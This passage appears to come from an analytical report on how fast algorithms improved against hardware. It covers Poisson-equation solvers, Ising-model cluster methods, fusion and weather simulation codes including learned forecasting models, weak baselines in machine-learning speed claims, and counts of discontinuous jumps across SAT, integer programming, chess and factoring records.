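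Progress was uneven. SOR accounts for 15.4 of the 24 doublings, all within three years, while hardware doubled about twice. Over the next 21 years, the algorithms in the table gained only three doublings and hardware gained at least ten. Multigrid then added 5.6 doublings in 13 years. That equals 39 years of progress at the rate from 1950 to 1971 but only seven at the average rate since 1947, so it isn't a jump by the second measure.

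The total also depends on n:

| Points per side | Gain from elimination to multigrid | Doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 65,536 | 16 |
| 64 | 16.8 million | 24 |
| 1,024 | 1.1 trillion | 40 |

Hardware speeds up small and large grids about equally, so the gains from algorithms and hardware match only for grids of about 64 points a side. *A Science-Based Case for Large-Scale Simulation* also states that algorithmic gains outweigh hardware gains on larger problems.

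The online essay *True Stories of Algorithmic Improvement* claims that algorithms whose running time grows more slowly usually bring either no practical gain or a speed-up of over a thousand times. SOR fits that pattern, but the later 8-fold and 48-fold speed-ups don't, and they would exceed a thousand only on much larger grids.

### A weak starting point

The largest step in the table is so large mostly because it is measured from banded elimination. Mathematicians had used plain relaxation since the nineteenth century, and the number of operations it needs grows as n⁵ log n. For n = 64 this is about 6.4 billion operations, nearly 700 times fewer than banded elimination needs. Someone who already used relaxation in 1947 gained a factor of 64 from SOR instead of 43,700. Measured from relaxation, the total gain through 1984 was a factor of about 25,000, or 14.6 doublings, which is less than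 hardware gained at either rate.

The dates in the table are also debatable. Magnus Hestenes and Eduard Stiefel published conjugate gradients in 1952, and Reid's 1971 paper revived the method for large grids. Radii Fedorenko described an early form of multigrid in the 1960s, about two decades before the table's date for it. The conjugate gradient entry assumes a good preconditioner, since without one the work it requires grows at the same rate as for SOR.

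The table also omits methods based on the fast Fourier transform, published in 1965, which can solve the Poisson equation on a regular cube in about n³ log n operations. At n = 64 that is 1.6 million, only six times as many as multigrid. On this simple problem, most of the gain that the table dates to 1984 was therefore available much earlier. Researchers could adapt multigrid to irregular grids and varying materials, an advantage that a count of operations on a uniform cube doesn't measure.

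Operation counts also leave out constant factors and the speed of memory. Swatski, Khuvis and Gobbert (2014) compared several methods for a Poisson problem in Matlab and Octave and found that Gaussian elimination was faster than relaxation and conjugate gradients. Modern elimination programs do much better than the 1947 entry suggests because they order the unknowns so that far fewer zeros become nonzero values that must be stored.

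### After the best possible growth rate

The growth rate can't improve any further because, as the Department of Energy's second volume points out, just printing the answer takes work proportional to the number of unknowns. Multigrid already achieves this rate, but only for problems with a suitable structure, and the same volume describes it as more fragile than the general methods. Much of the later research has gone into extending it to equations on which it works badly.

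Researchers can still reduce the number of unknowns by using an adaptive grid, which has closely spaced points only where the solution changes quickly. Colella (2018) describes a Poisson solver that handled 510 billion unknowns on such a grid. A uniform grid with the same finest spacing would have needed 280 trillion, about 550 times as many. The saving depends on the problem, since a solution that changes quickly everywhere needs closely spaced points everywhere.

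The same solver also runs well on many processors. With a billion grid points, it took 39.1 seconds on 64 cores and 0.97 seconds on about 4,000, so 64 times as many cores made it 40 times faster. Operation counts can't show this kind of progress, because the number of operations stays about the same.

### The Ising model and critical slowing down

Simulating a spin model means calculating an average over an enormous number of states. The best known is the Ising model, a simplified magnet. It consists of a lattice with L sites along each side, and each site has a spin that points up or down. Two neighbouring spins lower the energy by an amount J if they agree and raise it by J if they differ.

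At low temperatures most spins point the same way, as in a magnet. At high temperatures, heat mixes up their directions. On a two-dimensional lattice, the change happens at a sharp critical temperature of about 2.27, in units of J divided by Boltzmann's constant.

Even a 10-by-10 lattice of spins has 2¹⁰⁰ states, or about 10³⁰, so physicists sample states instead of listing them. The method that Nicholas Metropolis and colleagues published in 1953 picks one spin and calculates how much flipping it would change the energy. If the energy wouldn't rise, the program flips the spin. Otherwise it flips the spin with a probability that shrinks as the energy increase grows. At the critical temperature, a spin that agrees with all four neighbours has about a 3 percent chance of flipping, and one that agrees with three has about a 17 percent chance. A sweep is one attempted flip per spin.

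Successive states resemble each other, so the program has to run for many sweeps before it gets an independent sample. Near the critical temperature, the number of sweeps needed becomes very large, a problem physicists call critical slowing down. The lattice then contains patches of aligned spins of every size, up to the size of the lattice. Spins inside a patch rarely flip, and those that do usually flip back, so a patch changes mainly at its edges, which wander at random. A random walk needs about L² steps to cover a distance L, so the number of sweeps between independent samples grows roughly as L².

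More precisely, the wait grows as L^z, where z is an exponent that physicists measure in simulations. For single-spin updates, z is about 2.17 in two dimensions and 2.0 in three. In two dimensions, doubling L therefore multiplies the number of sweeps in the wait by about 4.5, and each sweep covers four times as many spins.

### Flipping whole clusters

Robert Swendsen and Jian-Sheng Wang found a way around this in 1987. For each pair of neighbouring spins that agree, their program adds a link with probability p = 1 − exp(−2J/kT), where T is the temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant. At the critical temperature in two dimensions, p is about 0.59. The links divide the lattice into clusters, and the program flips each cluster with probability one half. In 1989 Ulli Wolff simplified this by starting from one random spin, growing a single cluster with the same linking probability and always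 flipping it. A random spin is more likely to lie in a large cluster than a small one, so Wolff's method tends to flip large clusters.

The linking probability p makes these large moves statistically correct. Suppose that 10 pairs of neighboring spins across a cluster's border agree and 6 disagree. Flipping the cluster reverses these numbers and raises the energy by 8J. The cluster stopped growing at this border because all 10 agreeing pairs remained unlinked, which has probability (1 − p)¹⁰. For the reverse flip, the probability is (1 − p)⁶. The ratio of the two is (1 − p)⁴, or exp(−8J/kT), which is exactly how much rarer the higher-energy state should be, so the program never has to reject a cluster flip.

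A cluster can be as large as the patches that cause the slowdown, so one flip can make a change that would take thousands of sweeps of single-spin updates. In two dimensions the measured exponent for both cluster methods is about 0.25, so small that the growth is hard to distinguish from logarithmic. In three dimensions it is about 0.3 for Wolff's method and 0.5 for Swendsen and Wang's. *New Monte Carlo algorithms for classical spin systems* (Barkema and Newman, 1997) reviews several variants, including methods by Daniel Kandel and colleagues that apply the multigrid idea to spins.

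### A worked speed-up

On a two-dimensional lattice with 1,000 sites a side, the wait between nearly independent samples is proportional to 1,000^2.17 for single-spin updates and 1,000^0.25 for Wolff's method. These exponents suggest that Wolff's method shortens the wait by a factor of about 575,000, before accounting for constant factors and the time each update takes.

These matter a lot because single-spin programs are very fast. A spin needs only one bit, so programmers pack many spins into one computer word and update them together. In the early 1990s, one processor of a Cray supercomputer could update nearly 466 million spins a second this way. A cluster program instead has to follow an irregular trail of neighbours through memory.

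*Cluster vs. Single-Spin Algorithms* compares the computer time that each approach needs for the same statistical accuracy. Single-cluster updates were faster only on lattices larger than about 70 to 300 sites a side in two dimensions and 80 to 200 in three. The threshold was typically at the low end of these ranges on workstations and at the high end on vector computers, which are supercomputers that apply one instruction to many numbers at once.

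The two methods take equally long at the threshold, so the gain above it grows roughly as (L / threshold)^1.92, where 1.92 is the difference between the exponents. For L = 1,000, this gives a speed-up of about 165 with a threshold of 70 and about 10 with a threshold of 300. This speed-up equals roughly 7 to 15 years of hardware progress, at one doubling every two years. Using L^1.92 alone would overstate the gain by a factor of several thousand or more. On a lattice of 50 sites a side, which is below both thresholds, the new method saved no computer time.

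Cluster methods also gained less from parallel hardware at first. *Parallel Simulation of the Ising-Model* reports that a single-spin program on a 200 by 200 lattice ran 27 times faster on 50 processors. A Swendsen–Wang program ran only 3.2 times faster on nine. Clusters can span parts of the lattice held by different processors, so the processors have to exchange more information. A newer cluster method that kept its work local sped up almost in proportion to the number of processors.

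### Three orders of magnitude against seven

The nanoscience chapter of the Department of Energy's second volume makes a much larger claim and credits the underlying point to David Landau, a physicist known for his Monte Carlo work. It estimates that faster computers alone would have improved performance by a factor of 1,000 between 1970 and 1995, and that theory and algorithms improved simulations of spin models by a further factor of 10 million.

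The passage gives no lattice size, temperature or measured running time. Grace quotes it as anecdotal evidence. The report's purpose was to argue for major new investment in simulation, including research on algorithms.

The hardware figure of three orders of magnitude seems too low. On the preceding page, the same chapter equates 15 years of Moore's law with ten doublings, or a factor of about 1,000. At that rate, 25 years bring nearly 17 doublings, a factor of about 100,000. Even with a doubling every two years, the factor would be nearly 6,000.

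The figure of seven orders of magnitude is possible in theory, since the exponents alone for Wolff's method give a factor of 10 million on a two-dimensional lattice of about 4,400 sites a side, exactly at the critical temperature. But if the thresholds of 70 to 300 sites hold, Wolff's method is between about 180 and 2,900 times faster on that lattice. To run 10 million times faster than a well-written single-spin program, it would need a lattice of at least 300,000 sites a side, or nearly 100 billion spins.

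Other advances of those years also saved computing time. Packing spins into computer words sped up single-spin programs, and the comparison with cluster methods already includes that gain. In 1988 Alan Ferrenberg and Swendsen showed how to use one simulation to calculate results for a range of nearby temperatures, which saves many separate runs. If "theoretical insights" includes such techniques, and the comparison starts with a simple program from 1970, the total gain could be much larger than the gain from clusters alone. Nobody can check whether it reaches seven orders of magnitude without a stated calculation.

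Cluster methods lose most of their advantage away from the critical temperature, where the wait between samples depends on the size of the patches and not on the size of the lattice. If typical patches are five sites wide, single-spin updates need only about 30 sweeps between samples, even on a lattice of a thousand sites a side. Cluster methods could reduce this by a factor of about 20 at most, far too little to make up for their slower updates.

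Well above the critical temperature, clusters contain only a few spins, so flipping them achieves little more than flipping single spins. Well below it, a cluster often covers nearly the whole lattice, and flipping it mostly produces a mirror image with the same energy. Barkema and Newman note that simple single-spin methods are usually very efficient and recommend cluster methods for work near the transition. Many of the questions that interest physicists arise there, but an estimate of seven orders of magnitude for "model spin systems" in general is far too high.

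## Fusion and weather codes: progress in complete simulations

A faster method for the Poisson equation or a spin model speeds up one calculation. A program that simulates a fusion experiment or the atmosphere combines many calculations, and its developers often use a speed-up to make the simulation more realistic rather than faster. Fusion researchers have tried to express this progress as a single speed, while weather forecasters can compare their forecasts with the weather that followed.

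### Many parts and a moving target

Reynolds (2022) uses climate models as an example. The atmosphere model combines equations for air flow with separate models of chemistry and condensation, and may exchange data with models of the ocean, land and sea ice. These processes run at different speeds, so a time step that suits one may be far too long for another.

A large speedup in one part of a program can produce a much smaller speedup overall. Suppose a program spends 80 percent of its time solving one equation, and a new method solves that equation 100 times faster. The program then takes 20.8 percent of its old time, so it runs about 4.8 times faster. Even a million-fold speedup on that equation would make the program less than five times faster.

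Realism is harder to account for. According to *A Science-Based Case for Large-Scale Simulation*, the largest fusion calculations of 2004 ran for about 80 hours on 1,024 processors. They covered about a millisecond of turbulence and used a simplified model of the electrons. Simulating the electrons and their magnetic effects properly would take about 100 times as much computing. If a new method had made the program 100 times faster and researchers had used the gain to model the electrons properly, the run would still have taken 80 hours to cover the same millisecond. Measuring progress by running time would miss the improvement, even though the results would be much more useful.

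### Effective speed

A fusion experiment heats hydrogen to about 100 million degrees and holds it in place with magnetic fields. At that temperature the gas is a plasma, in which electrons have separated from atomic nuclei (ions). Simulations have mostly dealt with large-scale instabilities, which can destroy the plasma's confinement, and fine turbulence, which lets heat leak out.

The 2004 report's chart of "effective speed" in such simulations first appeared in Jardin (2003), *Plasma Science Contribution to the SCaLeS Report*. Effective speed is best understood as the speed a computer would need to do the same job with the old method, so it multiplies the gain from hardware by the gain from methods. The chart uses sustained speed, the speed a program achieves in practice. Fusion codes then ran at only 2 to 10 percent of a machine's peak speed.

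The chart compares the growth in speed from hardware alone with the growth after adding better methods. Grace estimated from this chart that hardware and methods contributed about equally to progress in physics simulations. As an illustration, if machines double in speed every two years, they become about 33,000 times faster in thirty years, and an equal gain from methods would make simulations about a billion times faster overall. The text around the chart gives no running times and attributes the gains only to "a number of advances in the formulation and algorithms".

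### The methods behind the gains

Much of the saving came from allowing longer time steps. An explicit method calculates the next state directly from the current one, but it becomes unstable if the step is too long. Take a quantity y that shrinks at a rate of 100y per second. With a step of 0.1 seconds, the explicit method calculates y − 10y = −9y, so the quantity grows ninefold at every step and changes sign. An implicit method applies the rate to the new value instead:

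new y = y − 10 × (new y), so new y = y / 11

In a plasma, the fastest waves force an explicit program to take very short steps, even when researchers care only about slow changes. Codes for large-scale instabilities first used partially implicit methods, which removed the limit set by the fastest waves, and then semi-implicit methods, which also removed the limit set by slower waves. Each step now requires solving a large system of equations, so these codes also benefit from better solvers like those developed for the Poisson equation.

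A change in the equations reduced the computation that turbulence codes need. Charged particles circle magnetic field lines many times before the turbulence changes much. Gyrokinetics averages over this circling and treats each particle as a moving ring, so the program doesn't have to follow every turn. Position still takes three dimensions, but velocity takes two instead of three, which reduces the total from six to five. On a grid with 50 points per dimension, removing one dimension alone cuts the number of points 50-fold.

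Another method, called delta-f, reduces the number of simulated particles. A program can represent a plasma with a random sample of particles, and the sampling error is inversely proportional to the square root of their number. If turbulence changes the density by 1 percent, measuring that change to within a tenth of its size requires an error of 0.1 percent, which takes about a million particles in each region. Delta-f calculates the known background separately and uses particles only for the 1 percent change. An error of 10 percent is then enough, which takes about 100 particles, ideally 10,000 times fewer.

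Grace found the evidence on jumps ambiguous, although each of these methods arrived as a distinct idea and might be expected to produce a step in the chart. A gain also depends on when researchers trust the new equations. Gyrokinetics, for example, leaves out fast motions, so it solves the same problem only if those motions don't affect the turbulence.

### What later work says about the chart

As part of its case for more funding, the 2004 report proposed spending about $20 million a year for 5 to 15 years, plus hardware costs, to develop an integrated model of a fusion reactor. Its editors acknowledged the criticism that the organisers had assumed computers would improve and asked scientists what they would do with them, instead of starting from the scientists' needs. They replied that the case was sound either way. The choice of examples and the starting point could both have favoured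 fast progress.

Nobody seems to have rerun the old fusion codes on the same machine, as researchers did for SAT solvers. Forecasts made with the chart offer a weaker test. Full simulations of a burning plasma, one heated mainly by its own fusion reactions, would need an effective speed 100 to 10,000 times higher. Jardin expected that they could be possible within 5 to 10 years if an aggressive programme began.

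Five years later, Tang (2008) still listed basic tasks for such a simulation. Researchers had to join the codes for the plasma's core and edge, join those for large-scale motion and radio-wave heating, and check the results against experiments. In the mid-2010s, fusion researchers still described modelling the whole device as a long-term goal. This doesn't refute the chart, because Jardin's forecast was conditional on funding, but it shows that rising effective speed on separate problems is a poor guide to when researchers will be able to simulate them all together.

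More recent gains are no easier to divide between algorithms and hardware. Mandell, Abel and Dorland describe dramatic speed-ups in GX, a newer gyrokinetic code, but these come from both a better way of representing velocities and the use of graphics processors. GX uses explicit time steps, so including electrons properly forces it to take much shorter steps, because electrons move about 60 times faster than deuterium ions. The same problem shaped the earlier codes, and the researchers have begun to add partly implicit methods to deal with it.

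The 2004 report makes a stronger claim for simulations of quarks, the particles inside protons and neutrons. It states that over several years, the gains from new versions of the equations "far outweighed" those from faster computers. Physicists place quarks on a four-dimensional lattice of points in space and time, and the computation needed grows as roughly the seventh power of the lattice's fineness, so halving the spacing between points takes about 128 times as much. The new versions gave accurate results on coarser lattices. If one gives the same accuracy at twice the spacing, and its steps need no more computation, the saving equals about 14 years of hardware progress at one doubling every two years.

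The steps do take more computation, however, and physicists also wanted to use more realistic quark masses. Halving the mass of the lightest quarks multiplies the computation required by 6 to 8. Here too, much of the gain went into realism. But quark simulations can be judged by how well they reproduce the measured masses of particles, without converting a better model into an equivalent speedup.

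### Weather forecasts and one day per decade

Weather forecasting has the best record of this kind, because centres issue forecasts every day and can soon check them. A common measure compares predicted departures from normal weather with the actual ones. Forecasters can then measure how many days ahead a forecast stays above a fixed level of accuracy.

In a 2015 review in *Nature*, Peter Bauer, Alan Thorpe and Gilbert Brunet estimated that weather forecasts three to ten days ahead had improved by about one day per decade. A six-day forecast was about as accurate as a five-day forecast had been ten years earlier. The gain was steady, and none of the many improvements to models, observations or computers produced an obvious jump in the overall score.

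One well-known change did stand out in the forecasts for the southern hemisphere. These used to be much worse than the northern ones because the southern oceans have few weather stations. Satellites observed these oceans, but their measurements were hard to use. A forecast starts from an estimate of the whole atmosphere's current state, which centres make by correcting a recent short forecast with new observations, a step called data assimilation. In the late 1990s, the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) adopted a method that adjusts the starting state until the model's run best fits all the observations over several hours. This made satellite data much more useful, and the southern forecasts nearly caught up within a few years.

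Researchers can separate the effect of better observations from that of better programs by running one unchanged system over decades of old observations. ECMWF did this with a system frozen in 2006. In the northern hemisphere, that system's forecasts improved much less over the decades than the forecasts ECMWF actually issued, so most of the improvement in the issued forecasts there came from better models and data assimilation, including the finer grids that faster computers allowed.

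How much of the improvement came from computing power is less certain. In 2022, Neil Thompson and colleagues estimated that it explained between 49 and 94 percent of the improvement in five fields, including weather prediction. They also found that steady improvement required exponentially growing computing power. This is plausible because halving the horizontal grid spacing gives four times as many columns of air and roughly twice as many time steps, so it takes about eight times as much computation. But computing power, observations and methods all improved together, so a statistical fit can attribute to computing gains that the other two helped produce. Some better methods are also practical only on faster machines, as in SAT solving.

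### Forecasts learned from past weather

In 2023, programs with no explicit equations of air flow began to beat the physics models. GraphCast, from Google DeepMind, is a neural network trained on 39 years of past weather. It takes the state of the atmosphere now and six hours ago and predicts the state six hours ahead. It then uses that prediction as input for the next step, and 40 steps make a ten-day forecast. In its developers' tests, GraphCast was more accurate than ECMWF's main physics model on 90 percent of 1,380 combinations of variable, height and forecast length. A forecast took less than a minute on one specialised AI chip, while the physics model needed a large part of a supercomputer.

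In its developers' tests, Huawei's Pangu-Weather, also from 2023, could typically forecast 10 to 15 hours further ahead than ECMWF's physics model with the same accuracy. At the earlier rate of 2.4 hours a year, that gain equals about four to six years of progress. This is a modest jump by a threshold of several years but falls short of the ten-year threshold that AI Impacts uses.

Weather centres then adopted the approach themselves:

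| System | In operation since | Gain reported by the centre | Cost compared with the physics model |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIFS (ECMWF) | February 2025 | up to 20 percent better on some measures | about 1,000 times less energy per forecast |
| AIGFS (US weather agency NOAA) | December 2025 | smaller errors in the tracks of tropical storms at longer range | up to 99.7 percent less computing |
| AIGEFS (NOAA, many forecasts at once) | December 2025 | 18 to 24 hours of extra skill | about 91 percent less computing |

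The gain for AIGEFS equals about 7.5 to 10 years of progress at the old rate. But NOAA measured it against its own earlier system, and the American models have long trailed the European ones, so part of the gain may come from catching up. NOAA also reported that AIGFS did worse at predicting the intensity of tropical storms. Both centres kept their physics models running.

The learned models still depend on physics models in two ways. They learned from ERA5, ECMWF's reconstruction of past weather, which combines observations with a physics model to fill the gaps between them. They also usually start each forecast from a physics-based system's estimate of the current atmosphere. The computing time for a single forecast includes neither this work nor the training. Training GraphCast took only about four weeks on 32 chips. The forty years of observations and the system that turned them into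 a complete record took far more resources, although the centres had built both for other reasons.

Some of the gain in accuracy may also come from making forecasts less realistic. Many of these networks were trained to keep the average error small. When the position of a storm ten days ahead is uncertain, a blurred storm spread over all the likely positions has a smaller average error than a sharp one in the wrong place. Newer systems such as AIGEFS produce many separate forecasts, which show what might happen better than a single blurred map does.

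### When the old method is a weak opponent

Speed-ups reported for learned models in other fields have often been much less reliable. McGreivy and Hakim (2024), in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, examined research that uses machine learning to solve equations from fluid mechanics and related fields. They looked for every article available by April 2023 that compared the speed of such a method with a standard one. Of the 82 they found, 76 claimed that the machine-learning method beat the standard one, and four reported that it did worse.

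McGreivy and Hakim then checked whether each of the 76 claims met two rules. A comparison had to be made at equal accuracy or equal running time, and the standard method had to be efficient for that equation. Sixty articles, or 79 percent, broke at least one rule. When McGreivy and Hakim were unsure whether an article had followed a rule, they usually assumed it had.

The first rule matters because standard methods can also trade accuracy for speed. Suppose a standard program runs on a grid of 64 by 64 points, and a learned program is 100 times faster but less accurate. On a grid of 8 by 8 points, the standard program has 64 times fewer points and needs about an eighth as many time steps, so it runs about 500 times faster than before. If it is still as accurate as the learned program, the learned program is slower. Without this rule, as McGreivy and Hakim point out, a method could appear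 orders of magnitude faster than the same method run on a finer grid.

They repeated the comparison for ten articles, using a stronger standard method:

| Problem | Published result for the learned method | Result against the stronger method |
|---|---|---|
| Two-dimensional flow | 1,000 times faster | 7 times faster |
| Two-dimensional flow | 1,000 times faster | 7 times faster |
| Two-dimensional flow | 40 to 80 times faster | slightly slower |
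| Advection (a substance carried by a flow) | 24 times faster | 10 times slower |
| Burgers' equation (a simplified flow) | 1,000 times faster | 10 times slower |
| Burgers' equation | 22 to 75 times faster | 4 to 10 times slower |
| Burgers' equation | 4 to 8 times fewer unknowns | 2 to 4 times fewer |
| Burgers' and wave equations | much faster | 1,000 times slower |
| Poisson equation | 2 to 3 times faster | 1,000 times slower |
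| Poisson equation | 12 times faster | 35 to 500 times slower |

The learned method kept an advantage in three of the ten cases. In both Poisson results, it had been compared with multigrid, but a direct elimination method turned out to be far faster on these two-dimensional problems. Multigrid has the best possible growth rate, but another method can still be faster at a given problem size. A baseline can also be slow because of how it was programmed. *True Stories of Algorithmic Improvement* describes a biochemical simulation that became about 100 times faster after a three-day rewrite from Python to C. Someone who compared a new method with the Python version would have credited the method with that entire speedup.

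Fourteen articles met both rules, and their gains were smaller. The speed-ups they stated were between two and five times, equivalent to roughly two to five years of hardware progress if speed doubles every two years. A claimed speed-up of 1,000 times would be equivalent to 20 years.

The reviewers also found signs that researchers leave out bad results. Physics-informed neural networks, which learn to satisfy an equation directly, are known to be much slower than standard methods at this kind of problem. In a random sample of 60 articles applying them to fluid equations, only seven compared their speed with that of standard methods anywhere. By contrast, of the 76 articles that claimed to beat standard methods, 61 gave the comparison in the abstract. This is a strong example of the selection effect that also favours fast progress in older series.

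The study is limited because McGreivy and Hakim judged the baselines themselves and reran mostly highly cited work on simple one- and two-dimensional problems. They say their evidence of unreported failures isn't proof. They also left out weather and climate, so the 79 percent figure can't be applied to GraphCast or AIFS.

Their rules still help in judging the weather models. The accuracy claims hold up fairly well. The models are usually compared with ECMWF's physics model, widely regarded as the best of its kind, and centres that spent decades building physics models have confirmed the gains in their own tests. The claimed savings in computing need a larger correction. AIFS works on a grid of about 28 kilometres and the physics model on one of about 9. If the computing required grows eightfold with each halving of the grid spacing, a physics model on the coarser grid would need about 30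 times less computing, which reduces the thousandfold saving to about 33-fold. The coarser physics model would be less accurate than AIFS, so the real advantage is larger than that, but expressing it as a single number requires deciding how much the finer detail matters.

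## How often jumps occur, counted by one rule

Progress is measured in formulas solved, digits factored or hours of forecast, depending on the case. The years-of-progress rule converts a step in any of these into the number of years by which it put a series ahead of its earlier trend, so jumps can be counted across all the cases.

Here, a step counts as a jump if it put the series at least two years ahead of its trend. The ten-year threshold that AI Impacts uses is too strict for software.

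Only results that beat every earlier result count as points. The earlier trend is the average yearly gain up to the previous point, measured from the start of the series or from the last clear change of pace. As in AI Impacts' method, a faster trend replaces the old one only from its third point, and the rule applies only to steps with at least two earlier points.

In the SAT reruns, for example, BerkMin solved 427 more formulas than Chaff. The best result had risen by about 98 formulas a year since 1992, so the gain equaled 4.3 years of progress. Two years had passed, which put BerkMin 2.3 years ahead. Kissat's gain of 183 formulas in 2020 equaled 3.9 years of progress at the 2014 to 2019 rate, which put it 2.9 years ahead. At the average rate since 2008, it was only 2.0 years ahead, right at the threshold.

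### The cases side by side

The table applies the rule to each series that allows it. Shares of the total gain are on a logarithmic scale, except for series measured in digits, rating points or forecast hours, because these already tend to rise by similar amounts each year.

| Series | Span | Steps | Jumps | Largest step | Its share of the total gain | Main cause of that step | Good enough for a rate? |
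|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAT, formulas solved | 1992–2023 | 16 | 3 | Chaff, 2001 | 44% | fast propagation for clause learning | yes |
| Integer programming, CPLEX and Gurobi | 1991–2015 | 17 | 1, perhaps 2 | CPLEX 6.5, 1998 | 17% | known theory finally coded | yes |
| Chess, top Swedish rating | 1984–2018 | yearly | 1 | 2008 | about 15% | new program and faster test computer | yes, but includes hardware |
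| Weather forecasts | about four decades | yearly | 1 | Pangu-Weather, 2023 | about 10% | neural networks | no, includes hardware and observations |
| Factoring, digits in the record | 1984–2026 | 13 | 3 | RSA-768, 2009 | 16% | more computing and better programs | no, includes hardware and effort |
| Qubits needed to factor a 2,048-bit number | 2012–2025 | 3 | 1 or 2 | Gidney's estimate, 2025 | 44% | combining recent techniques | no, too sparse |
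| Poisson equation, 64 points a side | 1947–1984 | 3 | 0 or 1 | SOR, 1950 | 64% | new growth rate | no, too sparse |
| Production-planning model | 1988–2003 | 2 | 0 | CPLEX 5.0, 1997 | 58% | better linear programming methods | no, sparse and selected |

Chaff's jump is by far the largest, but its size depends on very little baseline data. The best result rose by only 34 formulas between 1992 and 1995, or about 11 a year. At that rate, Chaff's 850 additional formulas equal 75 years of progress made in six, a jump of 69 years that would pass even the ten-year threshold. But solvers gained about 187 formulas a year in the seven years after Chaff, and at that rate the 850 formulas equal only 4.5 years of progress.

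In integer programming, version 6.5's tenfold speedup equaled 3.6 years of progress at the earlier rate. Even if a full year had passed since version 6.0, the solver was 2.6 years ahead of that pace. Version 3.0 was nearly 5.5 times faster than its predecessor, but it is a borderline case because its baseline comes from only one earlier step.

The three jumps in factoring are the records of August 1999 (155 digits), 2005 (200 digits) and late September 2026 (270 digits). No known new method caused any of them. Ten digits equal about two years of progress, and many of the challenge numbers are ten or more digits apart, so two records in quick succession nearly always count as a jump. RSA-250 followed RSA-240 within months but just missed the threshold, at 1.9 years of progress. The number field sieve did not produce a jump in 1996 because the team used most of the method's advantage to save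 computing time and raised the record by only one digit.

Some of the other evidence can't be used to count jumps. The time leap challenge and the study by Koch and colleagues each compare two eras, with nothing in between. The claims about fusion and spin models come without a list of dated measurements. The production-planning model has only three data points, and Bixby probably chose it because solving it had become so much faster.

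### How little a few jumps reveal about the rate

SAT solving had three jumps in about thirty years, which suggests a rate of 0.1 a year, or one per decade. If jumps happen independently at a constant average rate, the 95 percent interval for that rate is roughly 0.02 to 0.29 a year. At the low end, thirty years would bring 0.6 jumps on average, and the chance of three or more would be about 2.5 percent. At the high end, thirty years would bring nearly nine on average, and the chance of three or fewer would also be about 2.5 percent.

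The rate ranges from one jump every fifty years to one every three and a half years. The chance of at least one jump in the next ten years therefore ranges from about 19 percent to about 95 percent, so the record of one field can hardly support a forecast.

More data narrows the interval slowly. Twelve jumps in 120 years would also give 0.1 a year, with an interval from 0.05 to 0.17. Together, the SAT, integer programming and chess series contain five clear jumps in 89 years, or about 0.06 a year, with an interval from 0.02 to 0.13. A series without jumps is also weak evidence that jumps are rare. Chess had no ten-year discontinuity between 1984 and 2018, but a 34-year series would have about a 5 percent chance of containing none even if they happened once every eleven years on average.

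These intervals are probably too narrow, because jumps don't seem to be independent. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, reports that 15 of the 38 technological trends her group examined had a sharp change in their rate of progress. In 14 of the 15, at least one such change coincided with a discontinuity. She calls this a quick observation that someone should check. SAT solving fits the pattern, since progress was far faster after Chaff than before it. Integer programming doesn't fit, since solvers became about 1.6 times faster each year from 2007 to 2015, compared with 1.9 times in the years to 2007.

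### How the measurements change the count

The interval between measurements affects which jumps appear. Koch and colleagues summarise a study that compared the 1997 and 2002 versions of CPLEX on 758 integer programs and found a twelvefold speed-up. At a rate of 1.9 times a year, that is 3.9 years of progress in five years, so it does not count as a jump, even though the period includes the tenfold gain of 1998. The study that found the tenfold gain used different models, which explains some of the difference, but a longer interval always averages a sudden gain over more years.

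Sparse measurements can also create a jump. If we kept only the best SAT results of 1992, 2001, 2011 and 2021, we could not apply the rule to Chaff, because only one point would precede it. The ten years to 2011 would then count as a jump, 5.3 years ahead of trend. Adding a point can move a jump. If we include the 2019 version of CaDiCaL, which did not win its competition, the 2020 jump moves to 2019 and shrinks from 2.9 to 2.4 years.

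The choice of formulas matters even more. In the reruns by Biere and colleagues on the 400 formulas of the 2022 competition, Boehm1 solved 14, Posit 24 and Chaff 47. By the same rule, Chaff is less than a year ahead of trend and no longer counts as a jump. Limmat, the 2002 winner, solved 49. BerkMin, a year later, solved 77, which puts it about seven years ahead of trend instead of 2.3. SatELite-GTI, which was not a jump on the larger set, becomes one. On the 2023 formulas, that year's winner is more than six years ahead of trend, but on the other two sets it solved fewer formulas than earlier programs.

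Averages hide jumps on individual problems. If a new release solves one model in a hundred a thousand times faster and leaves the rest unchanged, the geometric mean speed rises by only 7 percent, about six weeks of normal progress for an integer programming solver.

Averaging only the hardest models has the opposite effect. In the study of the 1997 and 2002 versions of CPLEX, the average speed-up was 528 for models that had taken the 1997 version more than 27 hours. That is nearly ten years of progress in five years, although the same two programs showed no jump on the full set. In a similar study of later versions, up to 2012, the average speed-up was 4.7 for all models and up to 79 for those that had been hard for the 2002 version. Selecting models this way favours the new program, because it includes some that were slow on the old one only by chance.

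A jump's share of the total speed-up also depends on how researchers calculate that total. *The Discrete Dantzig Selector* (2015) cites a speed-up of 780,000 times for integer programming software between 1991 and 2015, while Bixby's slides give 1.1 million. The tenfold step is 17 percent of either total on a logarithmic scale. Lodi's direct comparison of the 1991 and 2007 versions found a speed-up of only 67.9 times. The tenfold step would be 55 percent of that total, compared with 22 percent of Bixby's total for the same years.

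### The 113 algorithm families

The series above cover only a few fields, and most attracted attention because of their progress. Sherry and Thompson's survey is the widest sample available. They identified 11 subfields, from cryptography to robotics, by comparing the courses of 20 leading computer science departments. For each subfield, they took one widely used textbook per decade since the 1960s, where one existed. They drew their 113 kinds of problem, which they call algorithm families, from these 57 textbooks.

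About half the families hardly improved, while 43 percent improved faster than hardware on problems with a billion data items. The 14 percent that far outpaced hardware had improved more than elevenfold a year on average, usually because a method whose running time grows much more slowly had replaced an exponential one. One example is arranging a search tree so that the average lookup takes as few steps as possible. The obvious method takes exponential time, but in 1971 Donald Knuth published one that takes time proportional to the square of the number of items.

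The median algorithm family improved by 6 percent a year for a thousand data items, 15 percent for a million and 28 percent for a billion. It improved faster than hardware only at about a trillion items.

These results don't depend much on how the researchers defined a family. Sherry and Thompson counted 128 families in an earlier draft, *Measuring the Pace of Innovation*. They treated all sorting as one family of 25 algorithms, whereas the published version has a family of 18 for sorting by comparison. In the draft, 13 percent of families far outpaced hardware, and 45 percent beat it at a billion items.

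However, the survey can't provide a count of jumps comparable with the table. A growth-rate formula stays the same until someone publishes a better algorithm, so any series of these formulas changes only in steps. The average family also had only 1.44 improvements after its first algorithm. The years-of-progress rule needs two earlier points, so it can't be applied before a family's second improvement, and many families never had one.

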